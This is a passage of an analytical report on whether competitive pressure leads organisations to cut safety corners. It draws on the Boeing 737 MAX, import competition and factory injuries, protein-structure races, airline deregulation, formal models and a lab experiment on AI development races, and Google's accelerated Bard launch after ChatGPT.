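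The flaw that contributed most directly to the crashes, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, is also the hardest to attribute to competition from Airbus. The committee classed it as a faulty design assumption, separately from production pressure. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. If that is true, he was not knowingly trading safety for speed, though a less hurried programme might have given him more chances to find out.

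Boeing had made similar mistakes on an earlier plane, the 787, which it mostly designed before Airbus launched the A320neo. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents. Accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA. Current and former employees told the committee that the problem went back to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which schedules and costs gradually came to matter more than engineering.

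The threat from Airbus therefore explains Boeing's choice of an old design quite well, and its determination to avoid new training fairly well. It explains less well why Boeing failed to notice or fix MCAS's flaws. The choice of an old design also fits the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which holds that threatened organisations fall back on what they already do. In this case, doing so created a danger, because the new engines made the old design less stable.

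### Factories facing Chinese imports

One company's history can't establish how competitive threats usually affect safety. *The effects of import competition on worker health* (McManus and Schaur, 2016) examined US factories during the rapid growth of Chinese imports from 1996 to 2007. It combined the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) injury records for individual plants with data on imports in each plant's industry.

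Their theory is that a company in danger of closing has less reason to prevent injuries, because it may not be around to pay for them. Suppose an injury would cost a factory $100,000 next year in insurance premiums and lost output, and $80,000 of machine guards would prevent it. A factory that is certain to survive would buy the guards, but one with a 40 percent chance of closing before the bill arrives would not, because its expected cost from the injury is only $60,000. In the model, managers at such a factory spend less time on safety and more on getting extra output from their workers, which may keep the factory open longer.

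Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product, which would make US factories busier and might cause more injuries. McManus and Schaur therefore tried to isolate the import growth that came from Chinese supply. They ran a separate test based on a 2001 change in US tariff policy, which exposed some industries to more competition than others.

The working-paper version, McManus and Schaur (2014), reports that Chinese imports grew by an average of 128 percent over five years. Growth of that size added about 13 percentage points to the growth in injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants and about 10 points at the median plant, but had no statistically significant effect at the largest. The tariff test gave a smaller estimate for the smallest plants, 6 points. On average, Chinese competition caused about 0.51 extra injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, compared with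 a total rate of 4.6 in all US manufacturing in 2012.

The main weakness is that factories report their own injuries. Workers who fear losing their jobs may hide an injury or work through it. If competition made them more afraid, the records would understate its effect, so underreporting probably did not create the result. McManus and Schaur also analysed injuries separately by severity, since a broken leg is harder to hide than a sore back.

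Competition also takes away money, which is a more serious difficulty for the claim about fear. Mao and colleagues proposed that Chinese imports lowered factories' sales and profits, leaving them with less to spend on safety technology and training (summarised in Fox School of Business, 2025). A factory that cuts training because it has run out of cash would make the same cut in a recession. Injury records alone cannot show whether a factory lacked the cash for training or could afford it but no longer expected to be open long enough to benefit.

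Another study seems to contradict the main result. In *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, Lai, Lu and Ng (2022) found that industries facing more import competition had lower injury rates. In an earlier version, Lai and colleagues (2019) attributed about 12 percent of the improvement in US manufacturing safety to imports.

Part of the explanation may be that they compared whole industries, where the mix of jobs can change. Lai and colleagues found that industries with more import competition had a larger share of safe jobs. Imagine an industry where 8 of 100 machine operators and 1 of 100 office workers are injured each year, for an overall rate of 4.5 per 100. Competition then eliminates 60 of the operators' jobs and makes the other 40 more dangerous, so that 4 of the remaining operators are injured each year. The operators' injury rate has risen from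 8 to 10 per 100, but the industry's overall rate has fallen to about 3.6. Import competition can thus make an industry safer on average while making its remaining dangerous jobs more dangerous, and only the increased danger in those jobs would count as cutting corners.

### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists fear that someone else will publish their discovery first. Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition to publish first has a similar effect in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

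In their model, working longer on a paper makes it more valuable but gives rivals more time to publish first. Suppose another month would make a paper 4 percent more valuable, but there is a 10 percent chance that a rival will publish in that month and take half the credit. Waiting gains about 4 percent and loses 5 percent on average, so the scientist publishes now, whereas a scientist with no rivals would wait. Important projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most important work least carefully.

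Protein research is unusually well suited to testing this because researchers deposit the protein structures they work out in a public database that scores each one's quality. The scores measure how fine a detail the experiment captured and how well the proposed structure fits the data. Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. They used facts such as the organism a protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it to estimate how important each structure would have looked beforehand.

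Projects at the 90th percentile of expected importance were 60 percent more likely to end up in a race between teams than projects at the 10th percentile. Researchers also finished them more than two months faster, in a field where the median time from collecting data to depositing a structure was about a year. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Adjusting for the size of the molecules made little difference to the results, which is some evidence against the possibility that important proteins are simply harder to work on. Hill and Stein also compared scientists who were competing to publish with structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of the genomics groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone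 else's. Quality fell more steeply with importance among the competing scientists, whereas it should have fallen equally steeply in both groups if important proteins were just harder. Better equipment at the genomics groups would not explain this difference unless it helped them more with important proteins than with others.

Researchers might also hurry to solve an important protein because the reward is larger, even without a rival. Hill and Stein therefore ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that perceived threat matters, since only the researchers' beliefs changed. But they reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

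In structural biology, later teams redid the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Cutting corners is much worse when the first mistake kills people or cannot be undone.

### US airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board limited price competition between airlines. After Congress deregulated the industry, many people worried that airlines would save money on things passengers could not easily see, as the economist Nancy Rose recounts in *Fear of Flying*. New airlines entered, and the older ones cut fares when a competitor such as Southwest threatened their routes.

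An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that fatal airline accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 after it, and that passenger deaths fell from 168.2 to 121.9 a year.

Better aircraft and air traffic control had been reducing accidents for decades, so these averages do not show that competition made flying safer. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. In one version of the analysis, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year, enough to halve it in ten years. Accident risk after 1978 should therefore be compared with this trend, and Rose found no increase.

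That is good evidence against a large and sudden decline in safety, but not against a small or slow one. The average airline in Rose's data had a fatal accident only about once every six years. Cuts to safety can also take a long time to cause an accident. Boeing employees decided how to describe MCAS in 2013, and the first MAX crash was in 2018.

Rose's main result was that higher profits went with fewer accidents. The study related each airline's accident rate to its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year, which helps rule out accidents as the cause of low profits. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin went with a 7.4 percent fall in the accident rate. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

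Good managers might both make more money and prevent more accidents, which would produce the same pattern even if profit had no effect on safety. To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The link between profit and safety became stronger, so differences between well-run and badly run airlines probably don't explain it.

The effect seemed greatest at smaller airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to confirm the difference, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that do not cause serious harm. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but at large airlines higher profits went with more. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, however, because a careful airline may report more of its problems than a careless one.

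The two results are compatible. Competition did not raise the industry's overall accident rate, but airlines that competition made unprofitable may still have become less safe.

### Conditions that recur where safety fell

In most of the cases where safety fell, outsiders could not easily see quality. A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet. The committee found that Boeing learned of this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the first crash. Until then, airlines could not consider the defect when choosing planes. The transport economist Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality of air travel but finds that airlines rarely compete on it.

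Protein research is a partial exception, because anyone can look up the quality scores. Researchers still rushed, because most of the credit went to whoever published first. Publishing safety information may therefore do little unless customers, employers or regulators reward the safer product.

Outside inspection also mattered. The FAA continued to regulate airline safety after 1978, and Rose suggests that it may have supervised large airlines more tightly, which could explain why their accident rates did not vary with profits. In certifying the MAX, however, the FAA delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four of the authorised employees knew about the test pilot's 10-second response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told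 the FAA. The FAA's draft review later concluded that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations. A regulator is therefore not enough if the people who do the checking depend on the company and the rules do not cover the new danger.

Financial strain made the problem worse at small factories and small airlines, but organizations seem to cut corners without it too. By early 2015 Boeing had reportedly lost more than $26 billion on 787 production, yet it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have paid for 2,000 hours of testing. Nothing in Hill and Stein's results suggests that scientists rushed because their laboratories were short of money.

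AI developers share the first two conditions. Customers cannot easily tell how thoroughly a company has tested a model, and companies do most of the testing themselves, voluntarily. Developers differ more in their finances. If the pattern in factories and airlines holds, a small developer running out of money is likely to cut more corners than a rich one facing the same competitor. If Boeing and the protein researchers are better guides, a rich developer may cut corners too, especially when it believes a competitor is about to finish first.

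## An AI race in the laboratory, and the models behind it

Hill and Stein treated hasty protein research as a sensible response to rivals. Theorists have applied similar reasoning to AI since at least 2013. In their models, safety takes time or resources, and each developer chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what it expects its rivals to do. The models don't include emotions, so any corner-cutting in them happens without fear.

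### Giving up safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between zero and some maximum. It then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

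In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, capabilities run from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, but makes the half of races it would have won anyway slightly more dangerous. If its safety level is above 0.5, the better odds outweigh the added danger, so the team cuts safety. Below 0.5, the danger outweighs the better odds, so it adds safety. Both teams therefore settle at 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

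The general rule for teams that know nobody's capability is:

safety level = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a limit of 1

With five teams instead of two, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety. Raising the maximum capability also increases safety, because skimping on safety seldom changes who wins when teams differ greatly in ability.

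Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, 33 percent if each knows its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without risking defeat. If it chose 0.5, the other team could win by dropping to just below 0.2, and an almost 20 percent chance of success is better than the zero it gets from losing.

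This comes close to the claim about disruption, since a leader cuts corners when a rival is just behind it but not when it has a long lead. But the leader decides by calculation, using only the difference between winning and losing, so a company defending a $10 billion business would behave exactly like one hoping to gain $10 billion. Prospect theory, in which people treat losses differently from gains, would predict different behavior from the two companies.

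### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

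The model also has a critical number of companies. A company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if there are fewer companies than this. If there are more, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the company that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every company $200 billion, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, winning the race is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or minus $20 billion on average. A company alone in the industry would stop. But if four rivals are racing, a fifth company that stays out can still expect to lose $80 billion from the catastrophe they may cause. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect to lose $68 billion. Joining is still the better choice even if the extra competitor raises the chance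 of catastrophe to 42 percent.

Dziuda put it more simply in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Since a catastrophe would also hurt companies that had stayed out of the race, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article suggests this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. They could want a rule that slows everyone down and still think it pointless to slow down alone.

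*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a developer gains no protection by waiting if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first. It also argues that American and Chinese developers are rationally minimising the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety work takes, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence. The closures are consistent with that account, but a company might also close a team to save money or after an internal dispute.

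In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it reduces the danger when there are fewer companies than the critical number and increases it when there are more. With few competitors, richer companies can afford more safety as well as more speed. This resembles Rose's finding that small airlines had fewer accidents when they were more profitable.

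Theorists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two can be the most dangerous number of competitors, although Polborn later co-wrote the paper in which danger rises with the number of companies. In the earlier model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and whether a catastrophe occurs depends only on the least restricted version. Loosening the restrictions makes a developer more likely to win. With many competitors, a small loosening barely changes who wins, so developers have less reason to try it. The result holds when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

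In Polborn's model, all developers end up with the same restrictions, and the developer that most wants to win determines how loose those restrictions can become. A cautious developer has no reason to stay stricter than its rivals, because the danger already exists and matching them doesn't increase it. Companies use the same argument when they measure a model's marginal risk instead of its total risk. If a small technical advantage decides the winner, all developers drop every restriction, even if winning is worth very little compared with avoiding a catastrophe.

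Gan estimated how much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between a race and a common rule. The prize's share is smaller if the other cause is removed first, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent. The prize matters a lot in each case, but its exact share depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

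### Where expectations about a rival matter

A prize can therefore produce a reckless race by itself. Fear can still matter, because in some models the same prize can lead companies either to rush or to be patient, depending on what each expects the other to do.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two companies that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. Suppose each company earns $10 million if both wait and $4 million if both release now. If only one releases now, it earns $8 million and the other earns $2 million. A company that expects its rival to wait should wait too, since $10 million is more than $8 million. But a company that expects its rival to release now should also release now, since $4 million is more than $2 million. Both companies can therefore rush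 because each expects the other to, even though both would earn more if they both waited.

Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". The fear is an expectation that could be mistaken and still come true once both companies act on it. Such races are more likely when being first brings a larger advantage and when the companies' technologies are similar enough to share flaws. But competition can also delay a release. If a rival's launch will reveal whether the technology is safe, a company may prefer to let the rival take the risk.

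Companies in a real race also watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when this risk is low, and may either race or slow down when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can profit by pausing until safety research catches up. The companies in the model care only about profit, so they can have reason to slow down even if they don't care about the public.

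Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its progress until launch can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a race is safer when teams know less about each other's progress. The results probably differ because Armstrong's model lets each team choose its safety level only once. A team that discovers a close rival there can do little except cut safety, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can also slow down and see whether the rival does too.

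### The rules of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each person to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Each earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 0.2 chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

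Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback, which would make the player lose everything earned in the game. The risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The following invented game has a maximum risk of 60 percent and ends after six rounds. The last two columns give each player's risk if the game stopped at that point and the player had won or tied.

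| Round | A's move | B's move | A's total steps | B's total steps | A's risk | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 | 2.5 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5 | 5 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 36% | 24% |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | 7.5 | 7 | 30% | 20% |

Player A wins by half a step. A earned 9.4 units during the rounds, and the prize brings the total to 109.4. A has a 70 percent chance of keeping it all and a 30 percent chance of getting nothing, which averages about 77 units. Player B keeps 7.6 units for certain, because a loser cannot suffer a setback. If A had chosen Safe in round 5, the players would have tied and each could have expected about 46 units. Choosing Unsafe in that round therefore raised A's expected earnings by about 30 units, even though it also raised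 A's risk from 20 to 30 percent.

At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the best choice depends on what the rival does, much as it does for the companies in Choi and colleagues' model. If each player repeats one move throughout a nine-round game, the average length under the rules, a player facing an always-safe rival can expect 59 units from Safe and about 49 from Unsafe. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, the player can expect 5.4 units from Safe and about 27 from Unsafe. Constant safety is much less stable when players can change moves, because a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe thereafter beats an always-safe rival at very little risk.

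### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and those predictions failed. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group and 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to influence how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but these choices did not predict how people played.

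After seeing the early results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Those players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest but statistically significant increase. But the researchers also recruited this group later, and South Africans made up 67 of its 97 players, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60 percent group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

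The researchers found their main result, that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe, in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions after these predictions had failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe move (the chance of an Unsafe move divided by the chance of a Safe one).

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for an Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round was 0.607, which is an odds ratio of 1.83 (*e*^0.607). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 percent of the time after the rival had done so. This estimate applies to a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 1.3 to 2.7.

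The researchers' preplanned analysis gives a weaker result, an odds ratio of 1.33 with a p-value of 0.057, just short of statistical significance. It allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Players were matched at random, so it is unlikely that reckless people were simply paired by chance, and some pairs probably became reckless together. But how strongly a player reacts to any single move is less certain than the main analysis suggests.

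### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The evidence about race position is much weaker than the evidence about copying. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player one step behind had about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe than a player who was level (coefficient per step of lead = −0.296, p = 0.048). When the researchers left out players' first-round choices, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). It was not significant in the planned analysis either (p = 0.064).

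The relationship also reverses when the player's own last move was Unsafe. In that case one has to add 0.466 to the coefficient, which turns −0.296 into +0.170, so that players who were behind became less likely to choose Unsafe. Combining the coefficients in the same way for each situation gives these estimates:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Odds of Unsafe when one step behind, compared with level |
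|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 34% higher |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Unsafe | Safe | 16% lower |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 19% lower |

The last three rows combine several imprecise estimates, so their exact sizes mean little. Still, falling behind was associated with noticeably more Unsafe play in only one of the four situations. In a simpler analysis that assumed the same effect in all four, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly so. Part of the reason may be that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. The paper's title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

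Money rather than fear could also explain the extra Unsafe play after two Safe moves, but the lower half of the table gives no sign that players reasoned this way. An Unsafe move earned 1.4 units more than a Safe one whatever the rival did, and only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could collect the extra money at no risk. A player following this reasoning would choose Unsafe when behind, whatever had happened in the previous round.

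Copying a rival does not require fear either. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often repeat their opponent's last move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which involves no race. A player might copy to punish the rival, to avoid being exploited, or because the rival's choice looks sensible.

The researchers also built a computer model in which players use simple rules, such as starting with Safe and then copying the opponent, and successful rules spread. The model reproduced the broad differences between the three groups, but it fit best with a lot of random behaviour. When successful rules spread more strongly, it predicted that Unsafe play would nearly disappear at a maximum risk of 90 percent, whereas the real players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

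Earlier experiments give some support to the idea of a catch-up effect. Fernández Domingos and Han cite studies of contests in which people often took more risk when they had little chance of winning. But *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) describes a laboratory race to develop an invention in which average effort was highest when the players were tied. This suggests that having a close rival may matter as much as having fallen behind, although effort is not the same as recklessness.

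### What carries over to companies

Players in the experiment bore the risk of their own Unsafe moves, and one player's setback could not harm the other. An AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, including the companies that lost the race. AI companies therefore have one less reason for caution than the players, who were often reckless even though the risk was their own. Falling behind was also safer in the experiment than it would be in a real AI race. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing an always-unsafe rival over nine rounds could expect 16.6 units from deliberately staying half a step behind, but only 6.8 from tying.

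The players also knew exactly what their rivals had done. An AI company sees a rival's launch but usually can't see which tests the rival skipped. If companies copy each other as the players did, they are more likely to copy launch dates than safety decisions. A company might then cut testing to match a rival that had tested thoroughly but worked faster.

Nobody in the experiment could regulate the players, sue them or refuse to buy an unsafe product. The players had no employees to object and no reputation to protect after the game. They were playing for about £2, and by design an Unsafe move was always faster and more profitable in the round. Real developers can sometimes test a model while they finish other work, in which case skipping the tests saves little time.

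Every participant also had a rival, so the study cannot show that competition made people act less safely. That would require comparing them with people who developed the technology alone or faced a weaker rival. The researchers did not measure fear either. They asked participants afterwards to explain their choices in their own words, but did not analyze the answers.

Both players started the game level and with nothing, so neither was an incumbent with a business to lose. To test fear of disruption, researchers would have to give one player an income that a faster rival could take away, then compare that player with one racing for a new prize of the same value.

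## Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google already had its own chatbot and had declined several times to release it. Less than four months later, Google launched Bard, which ran on a smaller version of the same technology. Google's decisions are useful to compare because they involved similar products, first without a serious rival and then with one.

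Microsoft launched its chatbot about six weeks before Google did. Microsoft had little search business to lose and hoped to take customers from Google, so its conduct shows how a challenger behaved in the same race.

### The chatbot Google kept to itself

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, began a chatbot called Meena as a side project. The team wanted to release at least a limited version. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. He is quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

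Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the program LaMDA. The two researchers asked Google to give outsiders access to LaMDA, demonstrate it publicly, and build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives refused, and both researchers left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company. Another engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

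Safety was one of several reasons for Google's caution. Executives also feared that a public demonstration could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Entrepreneur reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Mustafa Suleyman, a former Google executive who now runs Microsoft's AI business, recalled in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* that about half the people at Google thought LaMDA would never be safe and would undermine search.

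Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter, saying in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also said that the company had underinvested and had not taken the technology seriously enough, so part of the delay was neglect. When an interviewer asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how much safety and how much product quality had held the chatbot back, he answered, "It's tough to say", according to The Servitor's *Google’s Sundar Pichai Talks Bard, LAMDA, and PaLM*.

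These motives all favoured waiting while nobody else offered a good chatbot. A false answer from Google makes people trust its search engine less, a risk that startups don't face. Once ChatGPT had arrived, protecting the search business became a reason to launch. Incentives changed in a similar way for the disk-drive makers Igami studied, who waited to protect old profits and then hurried to avoid losing them. Google's earlier restraint is therefore weaker evidence of a firm safety standard than it first appears, although the company did listen when its reviewers objected on safety grounds.

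### Code red

ChatGPT looked like the first notable threat in decades to Google's $149 billion search business, according to a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times. Pichai declared a "code red" in December 2022 and invited the company's founders, Brin and Larry Page, to review its AI strategy. Neither had spent much time at Google since 2019. The company now planned to show more than 20 new products in 2023, along with a version of its search engine that included a chatbot. One Google AI employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly".

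Pichai has since described a calmer reaction. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he recalled feeling excited when ChatGPT came out, "because I knew the window had shifted", and said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Taken literally, this means that Google would have launched a chatbot at about the time Bard appeared even without ChatGPT, and that the threat changed very little. But he was speaking almost three years later, while the internal slides that the Times reviewed date from the weeks after ChatGPT's release and describe an effort to speed up.

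According to those slides, Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI technology more quickly. AI teams would do some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

A quicker review can be as good as a slow one, and some of Google's delays had little to do with safety. A former employee said in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a republished Bloomberg report, that before the code red, engineers sometimes struggled to get access to the company's best models. A plan to accept more risk, by contrast, changes which products pass, however well the review works.

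Google relaxed its standards more for some products than for others. In the slides, it gave priority to accuracy, safety and removing misinformation for the chatbot in its search engine. For other products, it would try to reduce hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it, for example by blocking certain words. Google's own analysis showed that its tools were worse at recognising hateful, sexual or violent content than OpenAI's tools, going by OpenAI's reported results. It was therefore accepting more risk in an area where it knew its technology was behind.

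That difference is consistent with the idea that a threatened company keeps its long-established checks and drops its newer, voluntary ones. Google had been protecting the accuracy of search for more than two decades. Two employees told Bloomberg that its ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, some cloud-computing products and sensitive subjects such as children or biometrics. But search also earned most of Google's money, so the company had a commercial reason to be more careful there.

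### A fairness score of 80 or 85

In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told the team it might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. According to Bloomberg, Gennai said child safety still had to reach 100 percent, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

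If a score of 80 meant that 80 of every 100 test questions got an unbiased answer, a threshold of 80 would allow 20 biased answers, while a threshold of 99 would allow one. Gennai's remark shows that Google was deciding which standards it could lower. Gennai was suggesting what might be acceptable, though, so the remark does not establish what Bard later scored.

Around the same time, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives who reviewed its most advanced technology. The New York Times heard a recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff, and its article appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. By her account, Walker told the executives that AI was the company's priority and that they should fast-track projects. Gennai summed it up as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives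 answered that they would maintain safety standards.

Google's response partly fits the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which predicts that organisations under threat centralise control and return to familiar routines. Decisions moved up to Pichai, Walker and the founders, and employees told Bloomberg that Google had separated the teams working on AI and restricted the mailing lists where staff used to voice doubts. But Google abandoned its routine of keeping its chatbots private, and its leaders used their increased control to release one to the public.

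### Bard's launch

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google thus came close to admitting that it had changed its release standard because the market had changed.

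Bard's first public demonstration included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. An older telescope had taken one years before. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after the presentation.

Investors were probably reacting to more than the wrong answer itself, because Microsoft's chatbot made similar mistakes that week and got a warm reception. The AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed this out in *Oops! How Google bombed, while doing pretty much exactly the same thing* (2023). Microsoft's Bing answered 100 instead of 50 when asked how many eggs a dollar would buy at 24 cents a dozen. A Times columnist who noticed such errors still wrote of feeling awe. The difference in reception suggests that Google's leaders had been right about their reputation, since the same kind of error hurt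 the incumbent much more than the challenger.

Google's staff found worse errors than the one about the telescope. One employee reported that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

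In March two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation and recommended that Google block Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google released Bard to some users on March 21.

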